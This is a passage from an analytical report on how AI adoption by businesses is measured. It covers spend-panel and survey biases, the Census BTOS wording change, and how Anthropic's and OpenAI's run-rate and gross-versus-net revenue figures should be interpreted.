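The COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to test this effect in surveys of people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of vaccinated adults, which researchers could use as a benchmark, a more complete statistic for checking faster ones. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the CDC counts.

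| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per round | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | Panel recruited by mail, with internet access and tablets for those who lacked them | 4.2 points |

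The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and missed the CDC figure. In April 2021, its 250,000 weekly responses produced a less accurate estimate than a random sample of ten people would typically give.

Weighting explains only part of this. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But the Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and it still overstated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos data using only age and gender, to approximate the Facebook survey's cruder weights. The estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11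 for the Facebook survey at that time. Most of the Axios-Ipsos survey's accuracy therefore came from careful recruitment rather than weighting. Dropping just the 21 people who had received internet access from Ipsos raised the estimate by half a point.

Later comparisons in other countries found errors of similar size. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses erred by 37% on average, while one with 2,700 erred by 14%. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found that 29 missed the official vaccination rate by more than chance would explain, with 24 of them overestimating it. The median error was 9.8 points. Small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues examined three more small or medium-sized American surveys, and two of them missed the benchmark.

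The two large vaccination surveys got the trend wrong as well as the level, although analysts often trust a panel's trend even when they concede that its level is wrong. The errors were only a few points in January 2021 and grew as vaccination spread, so both surveys exaggerated the increase. Bradley and colleagues point out that this can happen without any change in who responds. The same could happen with AI adoption. Suppose that adopters are always 2.3 times as likely as non-adopters to be in a panel. When true adoption rises from 10% to 20%, the panel's rate rises from 20.4% to 36.5%, or about 16 points. When true adoption rises from 50% to 60%, the panel's rate rises from 69.7% to 77.5%, or about 8 points. A constant bias of this size therefore exaggerates growth until true adoption reaches about 40% and understates it after that.

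The same arithmetic fits the American figures well. The Census rate rose from about 17.4% in mid-November 2025 to 24.7% in early October 2026. If adopters were four times as likely as non-adopters to be on Ramp throughout, its index would have risen from about 46% to 57%. It actually rose from 44.8% in October 2025 to 56.8% a year later. A steady bias could account for most of the difference in growth as well as the difference in level, so Ramp's larger rise in percentage points is weak evidence of faster adoption. Selection may not be the cause, however, because a steady difference in what the two sources count could have a similar effect.

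*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccination study, objects that no single number can summarize whether a survey suits every purpose, and that Meng's correlation doesn't help to judge how well a survey tracks trends. That is a fair criticism of the correlation, but the direct comparison with the CDC's counts had already shown that the large surveys overstated the trend. The reply's point that usefulness depends on the purpose is stronger. In March 2021 the two large surveys' rankings of the states by vaccination rate had rank correlations of only about 0.3 with the CDC's ranking, but by May the correlations were above 0.7. A biased AI panel might likewise rank sectors fairly well while overstating adoption in all of them.

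If a benchmark exists, analysts can also weight the data to match it directly. From June 2021, the AP-NORC poll weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that their vaccination rate matched the CDC's. Analysts could do the same with Ramp's data by weighting adopters and non-adopters to match the Census adoption rate. The adjusted panel would then add nothing to the Census estimate of overall adoption, but it could still show which products adopters buy. That breakdown might also be biased, because Ramp's adopters may not resemble adopters elsewhere.

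### Firms that leave, firms that join, and sellers that close

A spend panel's membership changes every month, which can lead to survivorship bias, the error that arises when firms or sellers that failed or left are missing from the data.

Firms leave a panel when they close or move to another card provider. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 customers pay for AI, and then 100 leave, only 20 of whom were paying. The other 900 include 480 payers, so the rate rises from 50% to 53.3% although no firm has started paying for AI. Departures can also lower the rate, for example when venture-backed start-ups with large AI bills run out of money.

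Departures can also distort past figures. If a payment company recalculates old figures using only its present customers, it drops the 100 departed firms, and the starting rate in this example becomes 53.3% instead of 50%. Recalculating removes a rise that came only from departures, but the new figures no longer describe the customers the company had at the time.

New customers also change the panel's mix, which could have a large effect on the measured adoption rate. At least six in ten of the firms now in Ramp's panel have entered since Ramp launched the index in spring 2025. The panel had just over 50,000 firms around the time Ramp published an adoption rate of 50.6% for April 2026. If none of those firms had left or changed its behavior by October, when the rate was 56.8%, the 35,000 newcomers would need an adoption rate of about 66% to produce the whole increase. That is roughly the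 rate among large businesses on Ramp. Newcomers can't account for the whole increase, because the Census rate also rose over those months, but Ramp's published figures don't show how much of it came from existing customers.

Lists of AI sellers also have a survivorship problem, because an analyst who compiles one today will tend to include sellers that are still trading and miss those that have closed. In a hypothetical panel of 100 firms, 20 paid for AI two years ago, six of them only to a chatbot company that has since shut down, and 30 pay now. If the list omits the closed company, adoption appears to have risen from 14% to 30%, when it actually rose from 20%. JPMorganChase's matching of payments to listed providers avoids this only if someone keeps closed companies on the list. Ramp's line-by-line reading of receipts should help, but its models still have to recognize the name of a forgotten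 product as AI.

An old list causes the opposite error, understating current adoption because it misses new sellers. The set of sellers can change quickly. According to Kharazian, the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October 2026, from about 4.1%.

### Following the same firms or counting current customers

An analyst can handle turnover by following a fixed cohort of firms chosen at the start, or by using a rotating panel of whichever firms are customers each month. Ramp's AI index appears to use a rotating panel.

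The choice can matter more than any real change in behavior. Suppose a panel starts with 100 firms, of which 40 pay for AI. Over the next year, 20 firms leave, including four that pay. Of the 80 that stay, 36 were already paying and four start paying, for a total of 40 payers. Another 40 firms join the panel that year, and 28 of them pay.

| Method | First year | Second year | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
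| Fixed cohort, only firms present in both years | 45% | 50% | 5 points |
| Fixed cohort, with departed firms counted in the first year only | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Rotating panel | 40% | 57% | 17 points |

Comparing the full original cohort with its survivors doubles the apparent rise, only because the firms that left were less likely to pay for AI. Restricting both years to survivors removes that effect and correctly shows that 5% of them started paying. However, survivors may not be typical, and a fixed cohort contains no firms founded after it began. JPMorganChase found that the newest firms adopt AI fastest, so the cohort's adoption rate will fall further behind the economy's over time.

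A rotating panel continues to include young firms, but it can't distinguish the spread of AI from the payment company's success in attracting a certain kind of customer.

Ramp's other spending index already uses a compromise, comparing only firms present in two consecutive months and then linking the monthly changes. Official statistics use similar constant-merchant methods. Linking removes jumps caused by firms joining the panel, but it also ignores what a firm was doing when it joined, so a new company that pays for AI from its first day never adds to the measured increase. The simplest improvement to Ramp's AI index would be to publish a fixed-cohort rate beside the present one. A wide gap between the growth of the two rates would suggest that new customers account for much of the rise.

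### Why totals are more fragile than rates

An adoption rate counts each firm once, which limits how much any one firm can distort it, but a spending total weights each firm by how much it spends. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of the panel's spending with OpenAI and Anthropic. The average firm in that 1% therefore spends nearly 400 times as much as the average firm in the rest.

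The top 1% of Ramp's panel is about 850 firms. If 85 of them, with average spending for the group, moved to another card provider, the panel's total spending with the two companies would fall by 8%, while the adoption rate would fall by about 0.04 percentage points. Kharazian describes the top 1% as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so many of them might also move at the same time. If investors became more cautious, many might cut their AI budgets at once, and the errors would not average out as they would among unrelated firms.

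Scaling a panel up to the whole economy makes the problem worse. Ramp has about one in 70 American employers, so a simple estimate of national AI spending would multiply the panel's total by 70. But if Ramp's customers included one in five of the country's heaviest AI buyers, the correct multiplier for those buyers' spending would be 5, and the simple estimate would overstate it 14-fold. The error in an adoption rate is more limited, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

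Ramp's data for October 2026 show how unstable spending figures can be. Among customers of its token-tracking product, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51.3% in the week ending September 25 to 60.5% in the week ending October 23, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Yet Kharazian reported that over October as a whole, token spending grew faster for OpenAI (2.1%) than for Anthropic (0.5%). Price changes may have contributed, but a few very large customers could also produce such swings by shifting work from one company to the other. Adoption rates moved much less in October, with Anthropic's rising by 1.1 percentage points and OpenAI's unchanged.

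Anthropic's accounts show a similar concentration from the seller's side. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research company Sacra, gives customer figures from the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed in November 2026 for its stock market listing. Five customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Over the 12 months to September, 74% of revenue came from more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000, with an average of about $2.2 million. The other 26% came from approximately 40 million smaller customers, who averaged about $230 each. If one of the five largest buyers is missing from a payment panel, weighting by size or sector can't make up for it.

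Revenue concentration also changes from year to year. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, as 程 (2026) reported in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, citing a Reuters story. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%. An analyst with one of the two customers' 2025 bills could have multiplied their total by 8.3 to get Anthropic's revenue for that year. Applying the same multiplier to any customer's bills for those nine months of 2026 would give an estimate at least 17% too low. The multiplier could change again at short notice because many of Anthropic's other large customers, 程 notes, have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time.

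Measures of customer concentration also depend on who is in the data. 许 cites an estimate by YipitData, a market data company, that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. If the estimate covers all customers, it is hard to reconcile with the prospectus. The 11,900 largest customers are only 0.03% of some 40 million, yet they provided 74% of revenue over 12 months, so the top 1% must have provided more. YipitData was presumably describing a narrower set of customers, perhaps one that leaves out many of the largest contracts. A panel without those contracts would understate both Anthropic's revenue and how much of it depends on a few buyers.

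## What surveys of firms and workers find

A survey can reach firms that no payment company serves and count free tools, which don't generate invoices. But the person who replies may not know what colleagues use, and nine in ten of the firms that the Census Bureau contacts don't reply.

### How the Census Bureau's survey works

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is the main American survey of AI use by firms. The U.S. Census Bureau divides each year's sample into six panels and surveys them in turn, contacting each firm every 12 weeks. After a year, the Bureau replaces the whole sample. Firms answer online. The Bureau discards late answers and does not edit the rest, so respondents' mistakes stay in the data.

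The questionnaire has 24 questions, most of them about general business conditions. A firm can answer the main AI question with yes, no or "do not know". For respondents unsure what counts as AI, the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* defines it as software that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Its examples include machine learning, voice recognition and predictive analytics, but no products familiar to office workers, such as ChatGPT.

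About 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025, according to Allen. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error around a rate of 18% would be about half a percentage point. Consecutive readings also come from different panels, so a small change between them may not reflect a real change in adoption. Allen averages four readings to smooth this out. Estimates for single sectors are much less precise. EIG, an economic research group, puts their standard errors at about 1 to 3 points, which means margins of error of roughly 2 to 6 points.

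The Bureau's weights distinguish only three size classes, and the top one includes every firm with 20 or more employees, so a firm with 25 employees and one with 5,000 in the same state and sector get the same correction. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 2.2% of responses, by Allen's count, more than twice their share of all firms. Their overrepresentation can't distort the overall adoption rate much, because about 90% of American firms have fewer than 20 employees.

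### The change of wording in November 2025

In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The last four readings under the old wording averaged about 10%, and the first four under the new wording averaged about 18%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

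Some of that 8-point rise would have happened without the new wording. A government shutdown interrupted the survey between the two versions, so the midpoints of the two averages are about three months apart. Under the old wording, the rate had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about one point every three months. The new wording therefore probably added about 7 points. The share of firms expecting to use AI within six months also jumped, from about 14% to about 21%, after the Bureau changed that question in the same way. Giving each version to a random half of one panel would isolate the effect of the wording more cleanly.

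In the European Union's business survey, about 21% of firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales and 31% in organizing their business processes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) concludes that the American jump came from firms reporting uses outside production, which the old question did not cover.

In manufacturing the rate more than doubled, from about 4.7% to 12.2% by Allen's figures, while in professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, it rose by less than half, from about 22.6% to 33.2%. The higher rate in professional services makes sense, because consultants can use AI to draft the reports their clients pay for, while a factory manager who drafts an email with AI is not producing goods.

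The pattern of AI use by firm size also changed with the new wording. Firms with one to four employees had one of the highest rates under the old wording, close to that of the largest firms. Their rate is now similar to that of other small firms and well below that of large ones. Large firms have more departments that might use AI, so they have more chances to answer yes when the question covers any business function.

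Plotting answers to both versions of the question as one series makes AI use appear to nearly double in a few weeks, and any growth rate that spans November 2025 is distorted in the same way. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* avoids the problem by charting only answers to the current question.

### The results for 2026

Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20%. It then rose faster:

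| Reading | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | 17.4% |
| January 2026 | 17.7% |
| Early May 2026 | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | 21.7% |
| Early October 2026 | 24.7% |
| Early November 2026 | 25.0% |

The January and July figures come from an analysis of the Census data by the office company WeWork that appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. The rate rose by 2.4 points in the five and a half months to early May and by 5.2 points in the next six months. The Bureau began using a new annual sample at the end of July, so the later readings come from different firms. The new sample can't fully explain the faster rise, since the rate had already risen by about 2 points between early May and July.

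The U.S. Census Bureau reports that, up to May, AI use increased among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In the spring, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, as did 32% of those with 100 to 249 and less than 20% of those with four or fewer. In Poleg's chart, the rate as of August 9 still rose steadily with firm size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

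Differences between sectors were larger. In early May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. Allen gives 8% for accommodation and food services at the end of 2025. Changes within a sector are harder to establish. The information sector's rate averaged 37% in late 2025, but the Bureau found no statistically significant rise from December to May because the sector's margin of error is wider than that difference.

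### Business functions and worker tasks

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a special set of AI questions that the Bureau asked from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026. Every panel received the questions during that period, and about 117,000 firms answered. That sample is large enough to examine small groups of firms, unlike the sample from a single round of the survey.

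Overall, 18% of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census working paper on the results, found that between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it.

The Bureau asked about 15 business functions. Of the firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Few used it in production, distribution or sourcing, which is further evidence that the old question missed much of firms' AI use.

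Firms also answered separate questions about what their workers used generative AI for. Among firms whose workers used it, 85% reported writing or editing, by far the most common task, compared with 50% for searching for information and 47% for analyzing documents. Of these firms, 65% reported no more than three kinds of task. Two-thirds of firms using AI said that it only helped workers with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

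### Asking workers

Each quarter, 5,000 to 6,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answer questions about AI in the online Real-Time Population Survey. Those with jobs read a short definition of generative AI that names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, and then answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who said yes rose from 35.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to 40.7% in the fourth quarter and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

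The question sets no time limit, so someone who tried a chatbot at work once in the spring could reasonably answer yes in the autumn. In November 2025, 40.7% said they used generative AI for work, while follow-up questions showed that 35.2% had used it in the previous week. A two-week limit, like the one in the Census question, would presumably give a figure between the two.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar survey in the United States and six European countries, and describes how this type of survey recruits people. A commercial company invites members of an online panel, who are not a random sample of the population. The researchers set quotas so that the sample resembles the workforce in traits such as age and education, then weight the responses to match official totals. As with Ramp's customers, weights can't correct for traits that nobody measured,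 and people who join online panels may well be keener on new software than others.

Two checks suggest that this bias is modest. The American survey closely matches official household surveys on hours, earnings and working from home, although its sample had no quotas for these. Its rate of ChatGPT use is also close to that of another survey, which chose addresses at random and included people without internet access. The second check is more useful because it concerns AI directly.

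Other errors lower the figure. Workers can report only the AI they notice, and someone who reads the AI summary above a list of search results may not think of it as using AI. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound. That holds for any use of AI, including unnoticed use, but there is less reason to think the figure is too low as a measure of how many workers deliberately use a chatbot.

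### Asking executives

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs a monthly online survey of executives, the Survey of Business Uncertainty. Before executives join, staff telephone them to confirm who they are and where they work. The November 2025 survey included questions about AI, and 1,032 executives answered.

Executives in the survey choose the technologies their firm uses from a list. The list includes text generation with large language models, visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and machine learning for processing data or images. A warehouse with robots could therefore count as an AI adopter even if nobody there had used a chatbot. Weighted by employment, 78% of firms used at least one technology on the list, and 54% used large language models.

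The survey also reports rates that count each responding firm equally, 69.4% for any AI and 46.4% for language models. Neither rate is the share of American firms that use AI, because large firms are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 27.4% of the sample but 0.9% of all firms, while those with fewer than 50 make up 38.2% of the sample but 95% of all firms. This design suits a survey meant to describe where people work.

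McKinsey's survey is harder to interpret. Tinkoff and colleagues collected 1,719 responses from people at all levels of their organizations, and their adoption rate of 89% is a share of respondents, not of companies. At least 595 respondents, more than a third, worked for organizations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more. In earlier editions McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world output, which does not correct the mix of company sizes.

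The respondents are also more likely than most workers to use AI themselves. About 1,490 of them, or 87%, used it in their own jobs, and 72% of those users were executives or senior managers. In the American worker survey, the rate for all employed adults was barely half that. Even among workers in management occupations, it was 71.9% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED. McKinsey's 89% is probably about right for large organizations whose managers are interested in AI, but not for businesses in general.

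### Europe and Britain

The European Union's official survey, which Eurostat coordinates and national statistical offices carry out, covers firms with ten or more employees in 32 countries. Firms report whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. In 2025, 20% of EU firms used at least one, up from 8% in 2023. Denmark had the highest rate, at 42%.

This is close to the 18% that the Census Bureau found for American firms at the end of 2025, but worker surveys show a clear American lead. In early 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across the six European countries, where rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. American firms were also ahead under the old Census question, with 7% using AI in production in early 2025, compared with about 4% of EU firms.

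Bick and colleagues suspect that the new American question still misses some AI use that the European list would catch. European firms were about five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as for production, and applying that ratio to the United States gives an adoption rate of 34% in early 2025. The rate measured with the new question later that year was only about 17%. The suspicion is reasonable, because a list can remind respondents of tools that a general question about "AI" does not bring to mind. But the calculation assumes that American firms divide their AI use between production and other work as European firms do.

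British estimates vary even more. Yotzov and colleagues list an official figure of 9% of firms for 2023, a 2024 survey in which 25% had made specific investments in AI, and a 2025 survey by the Institute of Directors in which 49% used it. Part of the difference is growth over two years, and the rest comes from differences in the questions and the respondents. Members of the Institute of Directors, for example, do not represent British business as a whole.

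The main surveys count different things, and their results are shares of different groups:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | About 20,000 US firms per round | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms (December 2025) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 US adults, including those without jobs | Any use of generative AI for one's job | 41% of workers (November 2025) |
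| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 US executives | Any of a list of AI technologies, including robotics | Firms employing 78% of workers (November 2025) |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people worldwide | Regular use in at least one function | 89% of respondents (May to June 2026) |
| Eurostat | EU firms with ten or more employees | Any of eight AI technologies, for any purpose | 20% of firms (2025) |

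### What respondents don't know

In the four rounds before the end of 2025, about 10% to 11% of firms answering the AI question in the Census Bureau's BTOS chose "do not know". These firms are included in the total, so their answers lower the measured rate of AI use just as a "no" does. Leaving them out would raise the rate from 18% to about 20%. If all of them used AI, it would be nearly 29%. The true rate is probably much closer to 20%, but the effect is large enough to matter when analysts compare the BTOS with a survey that doesn't offer a "do not know" option.

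Respondents who wrongly answer "no" are a more serious problem, because nothing in the data identifies them. Allen cites earlier Census research finding that most respondents who don't know say so, but that is hard to verify for people who don't realize how little they know. The person who completes the form for a company with 3,000 employees may not know what the sales team uses, whereas an owner with three employees can easily see what they use.

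Executives are better placed to know, as Yotzov and colleagues argue. They compared British executives' answers about sales and employment with their companies' filed accounts and found a very close match. However, a finance director handles those figures every week, so the match does not prove that the same person knows which chatbots the staff use.

Some employees also hide their use. Surveys in 2023 and 2024 found that many workers used generative AI without approval from managers or the IT department. The Census Bureau's special questions give some idea of informal use. Workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. John Haltiwanger, an economist who co-wrote the working paper, said in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the gap was smaller than the team had expected.

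But the firm's representative answers both questions, so the gap includes only informal use that the representative knows about. Workers' answers suggest that representatives miss a good deal of it. Firms that reported workers using AI for tasks employ 41% of the workforce that the Census survey covers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025, and 43.4% did in early 2026. If both surveys were right and covered the same people, practically every employee of those firms would have to use AI. Even counting only weekly users, the share would have to be about 86%.

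That is not plausible, so either firms fail to report much of their workers' use or the worker survey overstates it. The worker survey also includes government employees, whom the Census survey leaves out, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major cause of differences between surveys, because the executives in the Atlanta survey report such high adoption. But their firms are much larger than the typical American firm, so their answers can't show how much use small-business owners fail to notice.

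### Vague wording

The Census Bureau's change to its question is the best available test of any survey error, because the Bureau altered the wording but kept its sample and methods the same. It shows that changing a few words can move the measured adoption rate more than a year or two of real growth does.

The share of workers counted as AI users also depends on how often they must use it, as the gap between any use and daily use in the Real-Time Population Survey showed. Gallup found a similar gap among 23,717 American employees in early 2026. Half used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% every day (WICPA, *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds*, 2026).

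Firm surveys rarely specify how often a firm must use AI to count as a user. McKinsey asks about "regular" use, but its published definition sets no fixed frequency, so one respondent may mean every day and another every month. The Census question covers a two-week period, and a single use in that time is enough. Allen suggests that firms may read the question as asking about more substantial use, because the Bureau originally designed it to capture significant adoption. If so, some firms that use AI a little are answering "no" when the literal answer is "yes".

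Executives may also count their own AI use as their firm's. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, and slightly more than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves. The similarity could be a coincidence, but an executive who uses a chatbot to edit a memo has some reason to answer that the firm uses AI.

### Firms that don't answer

The Census survey has a response rate of about 10%, so the accuracy of its results depends on whether the firms that respond use AI about as much as similar firms that don't respond. Suppose that 18% of respondents use AI. If AI users were twice as likely to respond as other firms, the true rate would be about 10%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 31%.

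Nobody knows whether this error makes the rate too high or too low. An online questionnaire may appeal more to firms that are comfortable with software, which would make the rate too high. But AI is a small part of the regular questionnaire, so few firms would decide whether to answer because of it. An extreme difference in response between firms that use AI and firms that don't is therefore less likely than in surveys advertised as being about AI. The Bureau warns that its published standard errors don't measure systematic errors of this kind, and that estimating them would require special experiments or independent data.

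Paying people to answer surveys can attract the wrong respondents. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of participants in paid online surveys of specific groups had falsely claimed to belong to the group. The Atlanta survey avoids this by paying nobody and checking identities. Its respondents take part to share their views and to maintain their relationship with the Federal Reserve. These motives may attract an unusual group of executives.

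### The wish to appear modern

Respondents sometimes give the answer that makes them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. In surveys about AI, this bias could either lower or raise reported adoption. Allen notes that when chatbots were new, many companies worried about security, and staff may have been reluctant to admit using them. Now senior managers may feel pressure to show that they are using AI to become more efficient, which would raise the adoption rates reported in surveys of executives.

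There is no direct test of how large this bias is, but one piece of evidence suggests that it is limited. More than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said that it had not affected productivity. Executives who exaggerated their use of AI to seem modern would probably claim some benefit from it too. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because claiming to use AI is easier than claiming a gain in productivity, which a chief financial officer might have to justify. Comparing executives' answers with payment and login records from the same firms would be a better test, at least for tools that the firms provide.

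## Run-rate disclosures and the accounts behind them

An AI company knows what each customer pays, so its revenue figures avoid the selection bias of spend panels and the guesswork of survey respondents. But the figures cover more than business adoption, since they include consumers and buyers abroad. A bigger problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI published no regular accounts as private companies. For most of 2026, the public had to rely on their run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a year). Anthropic's recognized revenue, which is recorded for a past period under accounting rules, became public only in October 2026, when the company filed to list its shares.

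### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic adds two amounts. Willison (2026) quotes the formula as Karen Kwok, a columnist at Reuters Breakingviews, reported it in May from an unnamed source. The November version of Anthropic's filing confirmed it, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees from the past 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

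Usage fees are what customers pay for the tokens they consume. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly a year. A 28-day period also always contains four weekends, whereas a calendar month may contain five, which would make business use look weak.

Dogwood, a hypothetical AI company, collects $100 million in usage fees over 28 days and $25 million a month in subscriptions. Its run rate is 13 × $100 million plus 12 × $25 million, or $1.6 billion.

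Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. Usage provided 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year and subscriptions 21%, according to Sacra's profile. If the same split held in October, the run rate was annualized from about $4.9 billion in usage fees over four weeks and $1.4 billion in monthly subscriptions.

The filing warns that the run-rate figure relies on internal data that no outside party has verified, and that it is neither a forecast nor a substitute for recognized revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Ehsan adds that holidays can move the figure and that it can include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. Anthropic estimated that such customers provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion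 to $2.3 billion.

### One unusual month

Every extra dollar of usage in the 28-day window adds $13 to the run rate. Suppose one of Dogwood's customers forgets to set a spending limit and runs up an extra $20 million. The run rate rises 16%, from $1.6 billion to $1.86 billion, although the mistake adds only $20 million to the year's revenue. Four weeks later the charge drops out of the window and the run rate falls back. If a holiday lull cuts usage by 20% for four weeks, the run rate drops by less than 20%, to $1.34 billion, because subscription revenue doesn't change.

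Something like this may have happened to Anthropic. Willison (2026) relays an Axios report that one company spent $500 million in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Anthropic's Claude. Under Anthropic's formula, spending at that pace for 28 days would add about $6 billion to the run rate, about an eighth of the $47 billion Anthropic announced in May. The story comes from an anonymous consultant, who gave neither the month nor the client's normal bill, so it shows how large the effect could be but not that any particular figure was too high.

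Anthropic has thousands of large customers, so most such chance changes in spending should average out. A change by one of the biggest buyers is the main exception, because five customers provide about a quarter of the company's revenue. If all five halved their spending for four weeks, the run rate would fall by about 12%.

### What a run rate means when revenue is growing

If a company's sales are steady, its run rate equals both last year's revenue and next year's. Growth makes the run rate differ from both, and simple calculus gives the size of each difference.

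Let R be the annualized rate of revenue today, and suppose that revenue grows exponentially, so that the rate t years from now is R × e^(gt). Revenue over any period is the area under that curve. Integrating from one year ago to today, and then from today to one year ahead, gives:

past year's revenue = R × (1 − e^(−g)) ÷ g

next year's revenue = R × (e^g − 1) ÷ g

If revenue grows tenfold in a year, e^g is 10 and g is about 2.30. The past year's revenue is then 0.9 ÷ 2.30, or 0.39 times R, and the next year's would be 9 ÷ 2.30, or 3.9 times R.

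| Growth in a year | Past year's revenue | Next year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 × R | 1.00 × R |
| Doubles | 0.72 × R | 1.44 × R |
| Triples | 0.61 × R | 1.82 × R |
| Grows tenfold | 0.39 × R | 3.91 × R |

Revenue always equals R over some 12-month period. With tenfold annual growth, that period began about seven months ago and will end about five months from now, so it doesn't match any year in the company's accounts.

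The formulas assume steady growth, but Anthropic's growth slowed during 2025. Its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of the year, and its revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. That is 0.51 times the run rate, well above the 0.39 that steady tenfold growth would give. Revenue in the four quarters was about $0.38 billion, $0.79 billion, $1.38 billion and $2.04 billion, so growth slowed from 109% a quarter to 48%. When growth comes early in the year, more months have high sales, and the year's total is larger relative to the final run rate.

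The $9 billion figure was far too low as a guide to the following year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, 3.7 times as much.

News reports often treat a run rate as a year's revenue. Quartz (2026) gave Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $10 billion, more than twice the figure in the accounts. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* stated that OpenAI made $20 billion in 2025. That was a run rate, and OpenAI's audited revenue was $13.07 billion. Adding up such figures to estimate business spending on AI would badly overstate past spending, especially for the companies growing fastest.

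### Gross and net revenue

Both companies sell some of their AI through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. When a customer pays the cloud provider $100, the provider keeps part of it and the AI company gets the rest. Gross revenue counts the full $100, and net revenue counts only the part the AI company gets.

Suppose that the provider keeps $30 and that running the model costs the AI company $40:

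| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Cloud provider's share, as an expense | $30 | None |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 43% |

The choice between the gross and net methods changes reported revenue but not profit. Reported revenue is larger under the gross method, so the profit margin is lower.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* reports that Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners. Under accounting rules, the choice of method depends on whether the AI company is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, or an agent for the cloud provider. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Axios interviewed, said two companies with the same business model can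 reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and how they argue their case to the regulator.

The accounting method can greatly change how much revenue a company reports from a single sale. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when a customer spends $1 on OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts only the 20 cents it receives, while Anthropic would count the whole dollar.

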